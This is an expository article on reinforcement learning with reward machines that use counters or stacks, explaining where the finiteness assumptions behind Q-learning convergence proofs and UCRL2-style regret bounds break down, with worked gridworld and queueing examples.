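# Why Q-learning convergence and regret guarantees fail for reward machines with unbounded memory

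## Reward machines, unbounded memory and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In textbooks, that reward usually depends only on the agent's latest move, but in many tasks it should also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that delivers coffee should earn its reward at the office door only if it went to the coffee machine first. A reward machine handles such cases with an automaton that runs alongside the environment, reads events, changes its own state and outputs the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gave the automaton a finite number of states, which lets much of the existing theory of reinforcement learning apply unchanged. Later designs add a counter or a stack, which can grow without limit. The classical guarantees, that a learner ends up with the best behaviour and that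 it loses little reward on the way, come from proofs about finite processes. Whether they hold for the newer machines depends on how those proofs use finiteness.

### Rewards that depend on history

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a,s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Its discounted return is the expected value of

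r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. An optimal policy maximises this return from every state.

The coffee task breaks the Markov assumption because its reward depends on the agent's history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a 12 by 9 grid, where the state is the agent's position. The agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and walks down two cells into the office at (4,4), where it receives a reward of 1. If it had walked straight down without visiting the coffee machine, it would have made the same last move, from (4,5) to (4,4), but received 0. No function r(s,a,s′) on grid positions can give both rewards for the same move, so the reward is non-Markovian.

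### The machine and the product process

A reward machine, as Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, has a finite set U of states, a starting state u₀, a set F of terminal states, and two functions. A labelling function L(s,a,s′) tells the machine which events happened on each step ("coffee", "office", or nothing of note). The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the label to the next machine state. The reward function δᵣ sets the reward, which in the simple version is a number that depends on the same two inputs. The coffee task needs only two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "coffee in hand". Reaching the office from u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

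The agent can now make its decisions on the pair (s,u), its position together with the machine's state. These pairs are the states of the product process, whose state space is S×U (plus the terminal states). Its transition probabilities are

p′((s′,u′) | (s,u), a) = p(s′|s,a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s,a,s′)), and 0 otherwise.

This process is Markovian. The next position s′ depends only on s and a, the label depends only on s, a and s′, and the next machine state and the reward depend only on u and that label. The pair (s,u) and the action a therefore fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history. In the coffee example, the disputed move from (4,5) to (4,4) now starts from two different states, ((4,5),u₀) and ((4,5),u₁), and has a single reward from each. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the product earns the same expected discounted return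 in the original task, and vice versa, so an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original task.

Tracking the machine state gives the agent more to learn. The grid has 108 cells, so two working machine states make 216 product states, and four actions make 864 state-action pairs.

### Q-learning and regret

Write Q*(s,a) for the discounted return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

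Q*(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value. It does not know p, however, so it cannot solve the equation directly. Tabular Q-learning replaces the sum with experience. It keeps one estimate Q(s,a) for every state-action pair, and after each step from s to s′ with reward r it makes the update

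Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. One step changes one entry of the table. For a task with a reward machine, s in this formula stands for the pair (s,u).

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use the product to extend the Q-learning convergence theorem to their own finite machines, under the usual conditions on rewards, learning rates and repeated visits to every pair. Because the agent knows the machine, their algorithm can also work out, after each real step, how the machine would have responded to the same observation from every other state. It updates those entries too, which takes only a short loop when U is finite.

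Convergence concerns the limit. Regret measures what learning costs along the way, and its usual definition drops discounting in favour of the average reward per step. In Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, the gain of a policy is its long-run average reward, g* is the highest gain any policy can reach, and the regret after T steps is

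Regret(T) = T·g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

If the best policy averages a reward of 0.25 per step and a learner has collected 200 over its first 1,000 steps, its regret is 50. A useful bound shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, because the average shortfall per step then goes to zero. Bourel and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any product state to any other, which makes the best average reward g* the same from every starting state. Regret compares the learner with the best policy for the same reward machine, so it does not include reward lost by choosing a bad machine.

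### A task that needs a counter

Finite reward machines can distinguish between histories only by regular properties, the ones a finite automaton can check. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting how often the agent has reached a state as an example of something these machines cannot do. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) add conditions with parameters, such as "go back south by the same distance you went north", when the distance is unbounded.

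In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) respond by adding counters to the machine. A counting reward automaton has a finite set U of control states and k counters, each holding a non-negative integer. At each transition, the control state, the label and whether each counter is zero determine the next control state, the reward, and a fixed integer to add to each counter. The automaton may also make silent moves, which read no label. Its full memory at any moment is its configuration (u,c), where u is the control state and c the counter values. An ordinary reward machine is the special case that never uses its counters.

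Their running example is a gridworld with letters in some cells. The agent must see A some number N of times, then B, then C exactly N times, where N varies from episode to episode. Bester and colleagues describe N as uniform over the natural numbers, but no such distribution exists, since infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that avoids this problem. Each time the agent visits the A cell, the letter there changes to B with probability ½, and then stays B. N then equals n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The environment is still finite, since its state is only the agent's position and whether the letter has changed.

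Two control states and one counter suffice for the reward:

| Control state | Label | Counter | Next control state | Change to counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | A | any | u₀ | +1 | 0 |
| u₀ | B | not zero | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | C | not zero | u₁ | −1 | 0 |
| u₁ | none (silent) | zero | end | 0 | 1 |

To complete the machine, let a step without a letter leave the configuration as it is, and let a letter out of turn end the episode with no reward. For N = 3 the successful run is

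(u₀,0) –A→ (u₀,1) –A→ (u₀,2) –A→ (u₀,3) –B→ (u₁,3) –C→ (u₁,2) –C→ (u₁,1) –C→ (u₁,0) → end, reward 1.

No finite reward machine can reward this task correctly for every N. If a machine has m states, then among runs of 1 to m+1 A's, two runs of different lengths i < j must leave it in the same state, because there are more runs than states. From that state, it responds identically to whatever follows. If a B and i C's follow, the run with i A's completes the task and should earn a reward of 1, while the run with j A's is still j−i C's short and should earn 0. The machine gives both runs the same reward, so it is wrong for at least one N.

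A finite machine can handle every N up to some limit n, but each increase in n requires new states. It needs n+1 states to distinguish the possible runs of A's, including the empty run, and n more to record how many C's are still due. That makes 7 working states for n = 3 and 201 for n = 100. Bester and colleagues find the same growth in a harder office task with two counters, where the agent collects mail, makes one coffee per item and delivers everything. Their counting automaton has three non-terminal states regardless of the amount of mail, while the equivalent reward machine needs a state for every combination of control state and counter values.

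The counter keeps the description of the machine small, but the Q-table still needs a separate entry for each counter value. Suppose the agent stands next to the C cell in control state u₁, and that after each visit it must step off the cell and back on to see another C. With one C left to see, stepping onto the cell gives a reward of 1 immediately, so the correct Q-value is 1. With two left, the reward comes two steps later and the value is γ², or 0.81 for γ = 0.9. With three left, it is γ⁴, about 0.66. Starting from a table of zeros with α = ½, the first success moves the entry for counter value 1 from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the entries for 2 and 3 at zero. Those entries rise only after later steps taken at those values, as the reward propagates up the table one counter value at a time.

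### Stacks, and what two counters can do

A counter records how many events occurred but not their order. Varricchione and colleagues use a stack instead. Their pushdown reward machine has a finite stack alphabet Γ. Each transition depends on the control state, the label and the top stack symbol, and replaces that symbol with a string, which may be empty. The machine cannot read a lower symbol until it has removed everything above it. A configuration is now (u,ζ), where ζ is the entire stack content.

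A stack can imitate one counter. For the A-B-C task, the machine starts with a marker # at the bottom of the stack, pushes a □ for each A and removes one for each C. After three A's the stack holds □□□#, and the count is zero when # is on top. Varricchione and colleagues give a translation that works for any automaton with one counter. Subtracting more than 1 takes a few silent moves, because a transition can remove only one symbol.

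A maze task from the same work shows the extra power. The agent must find a treasure and then retrace its path to the exit. The machine pushes each move onto its stack on the way in and checks the moves off in reverse order on the way out. A pushdown reward machine can reward any deterministic context-free language, a class that includes all regular languages and nested patterns such as matched brackets. A single counter isn't enough for the maze because m moves with two possible directions each give 2ᵐ paths to tell apart, while a counter that changes by at most 1 per move can have at most m+1 values. For m = 20, there are more than a million paths but at most 21 counter values.

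How much counters add to a reward machine's expressive power depends on how many it has. Varricchione and colleagues show a strict ordering in which machines with one counter can express less than those with one stack, and machines with one stack less than those with two counters, because two counters can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. Roughly, the simulation splits the Turing machine's tape at the reading head, so that each half behaves like a stack. A stack of zeros and ones can be read as a binary number, so pushing a 0 doubles it and popping a symbol halves it. To double a number held in a counter, the machine reduces that counter to zero one unit at a time and adds two to another counter at each step. Two stacks need at most four counters, and a single counter can store all four values as the exponents in 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ7ᵈ, with the second counter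 used for intermediate calculations.

Each of those loops takes at least as many moves as the number it is working on, and the machine reads no labels during that time. The result does not hold without these silent moves. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, studies counter machines that take exactly one step per input symbol and notes that they cannot recognise palindromes, however many counters they have. They can recognise strings of n a's, n b's, n c's and n d's, which a machine with a single stack cannot. In that setting, stacks and counters can no longer be ranked, because each can do something the other cannot.

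Bester and colleagues allow silent moves, so their claim to cover every reward function a Turing machine could compute is sound. However, a silent computation may run for a very long time or never stop, and the agent has no reward for that step until it stops. When Varricchione and colleagues encoded maze paths in counters as base-4 numbers, the work per move grew exponentially with the length of the path. Using one counter or one stack is more practical, and is already enough to make the product infinite.

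### The infinite product

The product process for these machines pairs the environment state with the full configuration. Apart from the terminal states, its state space is S×U×ℕ for one counter, where ℕ is the set of non-negative integers, and S×U×Γ* for a stack, where Γ* is the set of all finite strings over the stack alphabet. The argument that the finite product is Markovian did not use the size of U, so it also works here with the configuration in place of the machine state. A history-dependent reward therefore still becomes an ordinary one. Donnelly and colleagues get a product of the same form from a machine whose states are the formulas left over after each event, and there may be infinitely many of these formulas.

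Both spaces are countably infinite, so their states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. Each counter value adds |S|·|U| states, and each stack length ℓ adds |S|·|U|·|Γ|^ℓ. With four stack symbols, there are over a million possible stacks of length ten for every pair of environment and control state. Bester and colleagues keep their product finite by fixing a maximum episode length, which caps the counter.

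Without a cap, the agent can reach large counter values in practice. In the A-B-C task, an agent that keeps returning to the letter cell until it changes will bring the counter to n or higher with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, which is one episode in 512 for a count of 10 and one in 524,288 for a count of 20. This probability is positive for every n.

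## Where the convergence proof for Q-learning needs a finite table

A learner can run tabular Q-learning on an infinite product by adding a table entry, initialized to zero, say, whenever it meets a new configuration. It is less clear that the entries still approach Q*. The standard proofs assume a finite table, but they use that assumption in only a few places, and some of those uses are unnecessary when the reward machine's memory is a counter or a stack.

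### One theorem behind the reward machine results

Convergence proofs for reward machines are short because they rely almost entirely on the 1992 convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue in one sentence that this proof applies because every update on the product still uses a next state drawn with the correct probability. Krug and Neider likewise apply the 1992 result to the product with their symbolic machine.

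*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that does not know the reward machine. The learner guesses the smallest machine consistent with the traces that contradicted its earlier guesses, and guesses again when a new trace doesn't fit. The paper shows that, with long enough episodes, the guesses converge to the right machine. The learner then runs ordinary Q-learning on a finite product. In a counting task, no finite machine is right for every N, so the inferred machine has to grow as the permitted episodes get longer.

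The older theorem comes from Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*. Suppose that rewards are bounded, so that |r| ≤ R for some number R, and that every learning rate is at least 0 and less than 1. For each state-action pair, let α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on be the learning rates that the learner uses on its successive updates of that pair, and suppose that

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

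Then, with probability 1, every entry Q(s,a) converges to Q*(s,a).

The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions. Their sum is infinite, so an entry can move any distance away from a bad initial value. Their squares add up to about 0.64, and this finite total makes the random noise in the updates die out. Because no single rate exceeds 1, the sum of the rates can be infinite only if the learner updates the pair infinitely often, which is the condition that matters most for a counter.

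Watkins and Dayan assume a finite world in their description of the problem, not in that list. The conditions of Krug and Neider's theorem also omit finiteness, but their definition of an environment allows any set of states, and one of their examples is an office with continuous coordinates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the requirement explicit by listing finite state and action spaces as the first condition. The theorem could not apply to the continuous office anyway, because a run has only countably many steps and the office has uncountably many positions, so no learner can visit them all even once. A counter is an intermediate case, since its pairs are countable and a learner could in principle visit every one of them infinitely often.

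### How the error bound shrinks

The role of the finite table is clearest in the proof from *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994). "Asynchronous" means that the learner updates only some of the table's entries at each step.

Let i stand for a state-action pair, and Q_t(i) for its entry after t steps. The Bellman operator F takes a whole table Q and returns another table, whose entries are the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with Q in place of Q*. Q* itself is the table that F leaves unchanged. An update of pair i then has the form

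Q_{t+1}(i) = (1−α) Q_t(i) + α [ (FQ_t)(i) + w_t(i) ],

where w_t(i) is noise, the gap between the one next state that the agent happened to see and the average over all of them. Given everything that happened before, its mean is zero.

Tsitsiklis first shows that the table entries stay bounded. This requires a separate theorem because he allows random costs with finite variance but no upper limit. In the proof, he picks a time after which the accumulated noise is small in all entries at once, and this is the first step that uses the finiteness of the table.

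He then deals with the noise in a single entry. Averaging it with the same learning rates,

W_{t+1}(i) = (1−α) W_t(i) + α w_t(i),

gives a quantity that tends to zero with probability 1. This is a classical result about one sequence of numbers, and the size of the table plays no part in it.

The third ingredient is contraction. Let ‖Q−Q′‖ be the largest difference between the entries of Q and Q′ over all pairs. For a discounted problem, ‖FQ−Q*‖ ≤ γ‖Q−Q*‖, so applying F to any table reduces its distance from Q* to at most γ times the previous distance.

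The proof combines these in rounds. Suppose that from some time on, every error |Q_t(i)−Q*(i)| is at most D_k. Pick a small ε with γ(1+2ε) < 1 and wait until the averaged noise in every entry stays below γεD_k. From then on, each update of pair i pulls its error towards a value no larger than γD_k, plus that small amount of noise. The weight of the old error is a product of factors (1−α), which goes to zero because the learning rates have an infinite sum. Eventually the error falls below

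D_{k+1} = γ(1+2ε) D_k,

and once this is true of all entries, the next round can begin. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each round multiplies the ceiling by 0.918, so 27 rounds reduce it to a tenth. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) still proves convergence with the same shrinking ceilings.

Every round contains two waits, one for the noise to settle and one for the old errors to fade. Each entry has its own waiting time. In a table of n entries the round ends at the largest of n finite times, which is finite. In an infinite table there may be no largest time, and for a learner that updates one entry per step there never is: at any moment infinitely many entries still hold their initial values, with whatever error they started with. If those errors are too large for the next ceiling, the first round never ends. (Tsitsiklis's separate proof for undiscounted costs also takes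 the smallest of a set of positive gaps, which could be zero in an infinite table.)

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh published a similar proof at about the same time, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (1993). Condition 1 of their theorem is that the state space is finite. The theorem also requires the sums of learning rates to behave uniformly across pairs. Read literally, this means that there is a time by which every pair's sum has passed 10, another by which they have all passed 100, and so on. On an infinite table this fails for any such learner, because after any number of steps most pairs have a sum of zero.

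### The contraction survives

Contraction is the ingredient that looks most likely to break on an infinite product, and with discounting and bounded rewards it holds without change. For any two bounded tables Q and Q′ and any pair (s,a), the rewards cancel and

|(FQ)(s,a) − (FQ′)(s,a)| ≤ γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max |Q(s′,a′) − Q′(s′,a′)| ≤ γ ‖Q−Q′‖.

The last step requires only that the probabilities add up to 1. On an infinite table there may be no largest gap, so ‖Q−Q′‖ becomes the supremum, the smallest number that no gap exceeds. If two tables differ by at most 1 in every entry, then for γ = 0.9 they differ by at most 0.9 after F acts on both.

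Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, allow countable state spaces from the start. They obtain a unique Q* from Banach's fixed point theorem, by which a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and they bound its entries by R/(1−γ). With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, no value exceeds 10, however high the counter goes.

Varricchione and colleagues draw the same conclusion for pushdown reward machines. The machine reads only the top of its stack, so it can give only finitely many different rewards, which are therefore bounded even though the stack is not. They correctly infer that value iteration, which applies F repeatedly to the whole table, converges to the optimal values. But value iteration uses the true transition probabilities and recomputes every entry in every round. Q-learning does neither, so its convergence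 doesn't follow from the contraction alone.

Suppose a machine empties its counter in silent steps, with a reward of 1 for each, and the agent receives the total. The reward for a single action then has no upper bound. Dividing the gap at counter value c by c + K, for some constant K, restores the contraction in this example. If the counter rises by at most 1 per step, F multiplies the largest such ratio by at most γ(1 + 1/K), which for γ = 0.9 is below 1 when K exceeds 9.

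### Convergence one entry at a time

Tsitsiklis's upper bounds apply to the whole table, but each entry depends directly only on the entries one step ahead of it. This local dependence is enough to prove a weaker form of convergence.

Take a product with rewards between −R and R, a discount factor below 1, and an initial table with entries between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ). Suppose the learner updates every pair infinitely often, with learning rates that satisfy Watkins and Dayan's conditions. The entries then stay bounded without any theorem about noise. Each update mixes the old entry with a target of size at most

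R + γ R/(1−γ) = R/(1−γ),

so no entry can ever leave the initial range. This replaces the first use of finiteness.

Now let e(i) be the limiting error of pair i, the lowest level such that |Q_t(i)−Q*(i)| eventually stays below anything higher. It is at most 2R/(1−γ). From pair i, the environment can move to at most |S| states, and the machine then has only one possible configuration for each of them. Pair i therefore has finitely many successors, meaning the pairs available at the next state. Choose any small η > 0. Each successor j eventually has an error below e(j) + η, and because there are finitely many of them, there is a time after which this is true of all of them together. After that time, every update pulls the error of pair i towards a value no larger than γ(max e(j) + η), while its averaged noise goes to zero and its old error fades. Since η can be as small as one likes,

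e(i) ≤ γ · max e(j), where the maximum runs over the successors j of i.

The same inequality applies to each successor, and to the successors' successors. After n applications,

e(i) ≤ γⁿ · 2R/(1−γ).

For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side starts at 20 and falls to about 0.0005 after 100 applications. The bound holds for every n, so e(i) = 0. The argument needs the noise to vanish in every entry. This happens with probability 1 for each entry, and therefore also for countably many entries together. The argument doesn't require finitely many successors either, because the errors are bounded and very unlikely successors therefore contribute little to the average.

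Watkins and Dayan's original proof provides an independent check. It represents each past step as a card that records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. To take action a in state s at level n of the deck, a player ignores all cards after the nth and turns over the rest from the newest down, looking for one with the same s and a. The player then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player receives the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player looks for the next match. If no match is left, the game ends and returns the initial value. With a constant learning rate of ½ and three matching cards, the game replays the newest with probability ½, the others with probabilities ¼ and ⅛, and returns the initial value with the remaining ⅛. Three Q-learning updates give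 exactly these weights to the same experiences, and the current Q-table is the table of optimal values for this card game.

As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real process. Watkins and Dayan pick a level of the deck above which the probabilities and rewards are close to the real ones for all states and actions, then a starting level high enough that a given number of moves will rarely fall below it. Both choices rely on there being finitely many state-action pairs. However, the value of a single pair hardly depends on the distant future. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, everything from step 66 onwards adds less than 0.01. A counter that moves by at most 1 per step can take at most 133 values within 66 steps, so both choices only have to work for a finite set of pairs.

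Regehr and Ayoub's version of the proof fits this reading. They state that, in countable processes, the card game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones for each state-action pair separately. Their final theorem, in which the entire table converges uniformly, covers only finite processes.

### Uniform convergence and speed

Uniform convergence means that the largest error in the table goes to zero. On an infinite table this generally fails, even when every entry converges. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 each time its counter rises, and one action always raises it. With γ = 0.9, that action has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 at every counter value. If the table starts at zero, then after any finite number of steps the learner has updated only finitely many entries, so infinitely many others are still wrong by 10 and the largest error is still 10.

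The choice of initial Q-values can hide the problem. In the A-B-C task, the true Q-value is close to zero when many C's are still to come, because the reward is far away. A table of zeros is therefore almost correct at high counter values before any learning. If every entry starts at 1 instead, the largest error stays close to 1 however long learning runs.

No fixed number of steps can guarantee that the whole table is within a chosen error, because there is always a counter value that the agent cannot have reached by then. Convergence of each entry doesn't give a common rate either, because how quickly an entry improves depends on how often the agent returns to it.

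### Whether a counter comes back

The derivation above assumes that every state-action pair is updated infinitely often. In a finite process, a learner can usually ensure this by occasionally taking a random action. With an unbounded counter, random actions can move the count away from earlier values permanently, so pairs with those values are updated only finitely many times.

One example is an environment with one state and five actions. Three actions raise the counter by 1 and two lower it by 1 (at zero, lowering has no effect). The machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the counter drops from 1 to 0, and the run never ends. The learner starts at counter value 1 with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random. Until it receives its first reward, every update combines a reward of zero with estimates of zero, so all actions stay tied and the counter rises with probability 0.6 and falls with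 probability 0.4.

Let h be the probability that the counter ever gets one level lower than it is now. Either it falls at once, or it rises and then has to come down twice, so

h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the correct one for a walk with an upward drift. The learner therefore has a 1/3 probability of never receiving any reward, in which case its table stays at zero forever. The optimal policy alternates between lowering and raising the counter, so the true value of lowering it at level 1 is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or about 5.3 for γ = 0.9. Tabular Q-learning fails in a third of all runs because the visiting condition doesn't hold, even though rewards are bounded, the discount factor is below 1 and the learning rates can be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

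If the counter keeps drifting this way, the learner gets little experience at each level. After a visit to a given level, the counter moves up and never returns with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The expected number of visits is therefore 1/0.2 = 5, whether the level is 3 or 3,000, and those visits are split among all the pairs at that level. The learner does not improve with time, because it keeps moving to new levels where it has almost no experience.

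Q-learning can learn from any behaviour that visits all state-action pairs often enough, so an agent could avoid this by lowering the counter more often than it raises it. It would first need to know which actions lower the counter, and in a larger environment this may depend on where the agent is.

*On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) proves the same kind of failure for a wide class of learners. The paper calls a learner local if it chooses its action from numbers stored at the current state and updates those numbers using only the state it moves to next. Q-learning is local. In the processes studied, the state is the lengths of two queues, and all unvisited states start with the same stored numbers.

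One example from Ayesta and colleagues has a single server and two queues. For illustration, suppose jobs arrive at each queue at rate 1, and the server works at rate 1.1 while both queues have jobs and at rate 12 when only one does. Always serving queue 1 first keeps both queues from growing without limit. Queue 1 is empty about 9% of the time, and the server works fast enough in those periods to clear an average of 1.09 jobs per unit of time from queue 2, just above the arrival rate. Always serving queue 2 first works equally well. A learner that chooses at random, as it might in states it has never seen, serves each queue at rate 0.55, which is below the arrival rate, so both queues grow and lead it to more states it has never seen. Ayesta and colleagues prove that, under conditions on these drifts and on the initial numbers, any local learner can keep moving into new states in this way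 and never return, even though a stable policy exists.

Their result is compatible with the entry-by-entry derivation, because a learner that escapes updates each state-action pair only finitely often. They report that they know of no earlier results on learning from a single ongoing run in such spaces, as opposed to learning from a simulator that can restart anywhere. Watkins and Dayan had remarked that, under the conditions of their theorem, no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy with fewer visits. That is true if every state may behave differently from all others. But a counter follows the same few rules at every level above zero, and a learner that exploits this can find an optimal policy with fewer visits.

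### Visits that come too rarely

Reversing the odds restores the visiting condition. If the counter rises with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.6, it keeps returning to zero, so with probability 1 it visits every level infinitely often. If every action is also tried infinitely often at each level, every entry of the table converges.

The visits become rare very quickly, however. Call the stretch from level 1 until the counter next reaches zero an excursion. The probability that an excursion reaches level n is given by the gambler's ruin formula,

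(1.5 − 1) / (1.5ⁿ − 1),

where 1.5 is the ratio 0.6/0.4.

| Level | Excursions per arrival, on average | Expected steps from zero to first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 74 |
| 10 | 113 | 800 |
| 20 | 6,650 | 49,800 |
| 50 | 1.3 billion | 9.6 billion |

An entry needs many updates before its noise averages out, so one visit is not enough. In the long run the counter is at level 20 in about one step out of 10,000, and at level 50 in about one step out of 1.9 billion. A particular stack is visited even less often, because the visits at each length are split between all stacks of that length. If the machine pushes one of two symbols at random, and the stack grows and shrinks with the same probabilities as the counter, a particular stack of 20 symbols occurs once in a few billion excursions.

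With equal odds, the counter still returns to each level with probability 1, but the expected time between visits is infinite. Entry-by-entry convergence does not distinguish between these cases, since it gives the same guarantee for an entry that the learner updates every few steps as for one that it will not update within any practical amount of training.

Episodic tasks are safer if every episode ends. In the A-B-C task, each count has a positive probability of occurring in a new episode, so a learner that keeps exploring reaches every count infinitely often over infinitely many episodes. Restarts don't help if an episode ends only when the counter returns to zero. If the counter rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4, a third of all episodes that start at level 1 never end, and the learner eventually gets stuck in one of them.

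### A rate for finite machines

For finite reward machines, researchers have now proved explicit convergence rates as well as convergence in the limit. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) gives the first such rate for average-reward Q-learning with reward machines. An option is a small policy that the agent follows for several steps before choosing again, such as "go to the coffee machine".

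Without discounting, F no longer contracts in the usual sense, and the Q-values are only determined up to a constant. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) illustrates the problem with a process that has one state-action pair and a reward of 1. The update adds α/(k+h) at step k, for constants α and h. The sum of these amounts is infinite, so the entry grows without limit even though there is nothing left to learn. Saha and colleagues therefore measure error by its span, half the difference between the largest and smallest entries, which ignores any constant added to the whole table. They show that J successive applications of F shrink the span by a factor γ below 1, where γ is a property of the process and not a discount factor.

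For the version that updates its estimates after every single action, the expected squared span of the error after k iterations is at most of order

(1/k) · [ Δ₀² + (sp(Q*)² + |S| J⁴) / (1−γ)³ ],

leaving out logarithmic factors. Δ₀ is the initial error and sp(Q*) the span of the optimal values. The typical error falls like 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as many iterations.

This bound depends on the size of the table through both |S| and J, and the only general upper limit on J is the number of state-option pairs. In the worst case, J equals that limit. If the number of options stays fixed, the term |S|J⁴ then grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so a hundred times as many states make it ten billion times larger. J may be much smaller in practice.

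The iterations also require a finite table because they are synchronous, meaning each one updates every entry. With ordinary actions as the options, each iteration would update 864 entries for the coffee task, and 86,832 for a finite machine that counts to 100 in the A-B-C task on a grid of the same size. With an unbounded counter, the first iteration would never finish. Asynchronous methods avoid this problem, but their average-reward theory also fixes the number of entries in advance: *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) uses a vector of d components throughout and proves convergence in the limit.

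Two other parts of the bound can fail when the machine has a counter. Saha and colleagues assume that under every fixed rule for choosing options, the process has a single set of states to which it keeps returning. If a rule makes the counter drift upwards, there is no such set. The span of Q* can also be infinite. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends at counter value zero, and the agent can stay there or lower the counter by at most 1 per step. An agent that starts at counter value n misses n rewards on its way down, so the optimal values at n and at zero differ by about n. This difference grows without limit as n increases, so the right-hand side of the bound is infinite for every k.

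## Where regret bounds need finitely many machine states

The proofs of regret bounds for finite reward machines depend on the number of state-action pairs the learner can be wrong about and the time it takes to travel between states. An unbounded counter makes both infinite. A good algorithm can keep regret from growing with the number of pairs, but the dependence on travel time is harder to remove.

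### Optimism and the price of a new state

Most of these bounds come from learners that are optimistic under uncertainty. The standard example is UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010). *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) restates it step by step. UCRL2 works in phases and follows one fixed policy in each. At the start of a phase, it computes how often each state-action pair has led to each next state, and builds a confidence set around these frequencies. After N visits to a pair, the width of its set is proportional to 1/√N. Among all processes within these sets, UCRL2 picks the one with the highest possible average reward and the policy that achieves it. It follows this policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled, then starts a new phase.

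If the confidence sets contain the true process, the average reward that UCRL2 computes for its policy is at least g*, apart from a small computational error. Any shortfall in the reward the agent earns must then come from state-action pairs where the chosen model is wrong. The agent visits those pairs as it follows the policy, so their confidence sets become narrower.

The cost of a wrong model depends on the diameter D. For each ordered pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest and compute its expected travel time. The diameter is the largest of these times. With rewards between 0 and 1, starting in a good state can be worth at most D more than starting in a bad one, because an agent in the bad state can travel to the good one and miss at most D rewards on the way. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of possible next states, the regret is therefore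 at most of order

D · (1/√N₁ + 1/√N₂ + … + 1/√N_T),

where N_t is how often the agent has visited the pair it uses at step t, including that visit.

The next step in the proof is to add up the terms for each pair. A pair with n visits contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. For 100 visits the sum is about 18.6. With S states and A actions, the total over all SA pairs is largest when the agent spreads its T visits evenly, so it is at most 2√(SAT). In the coffee task, which has 864 pairs, this limit is about 59,000 after a million steps, or 0.06 per step, and quadrupling T halves the figure per step. But if the agent reaches a new configuration at every step, every term equals 1 and the sum is T, so the bound allows the learner to do as badly at the end as at the beginning.

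UCRL2's regret bound is of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. Later algorithms reduce this to √(DSAT), and Anselmi and colleagues quote a matching lower bound of 0.015√(DSAT) for the worst process with given D, S and A. All of these bounds grow with the number of product states when they are applied directly to the product of an environment and a reward machine.

### Learning the environment and the machine separately

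Much of that growth is unnecessary. In the coffee task, the chance of moving from one cell to the next does not depend on whether the agent is carrying coffee, but UCRL2 on the product learns it separately for each machine state. In the A-B-C task, with a finite machine that counts to 100, UCRL2 would learn the same grid transitions 201 times.

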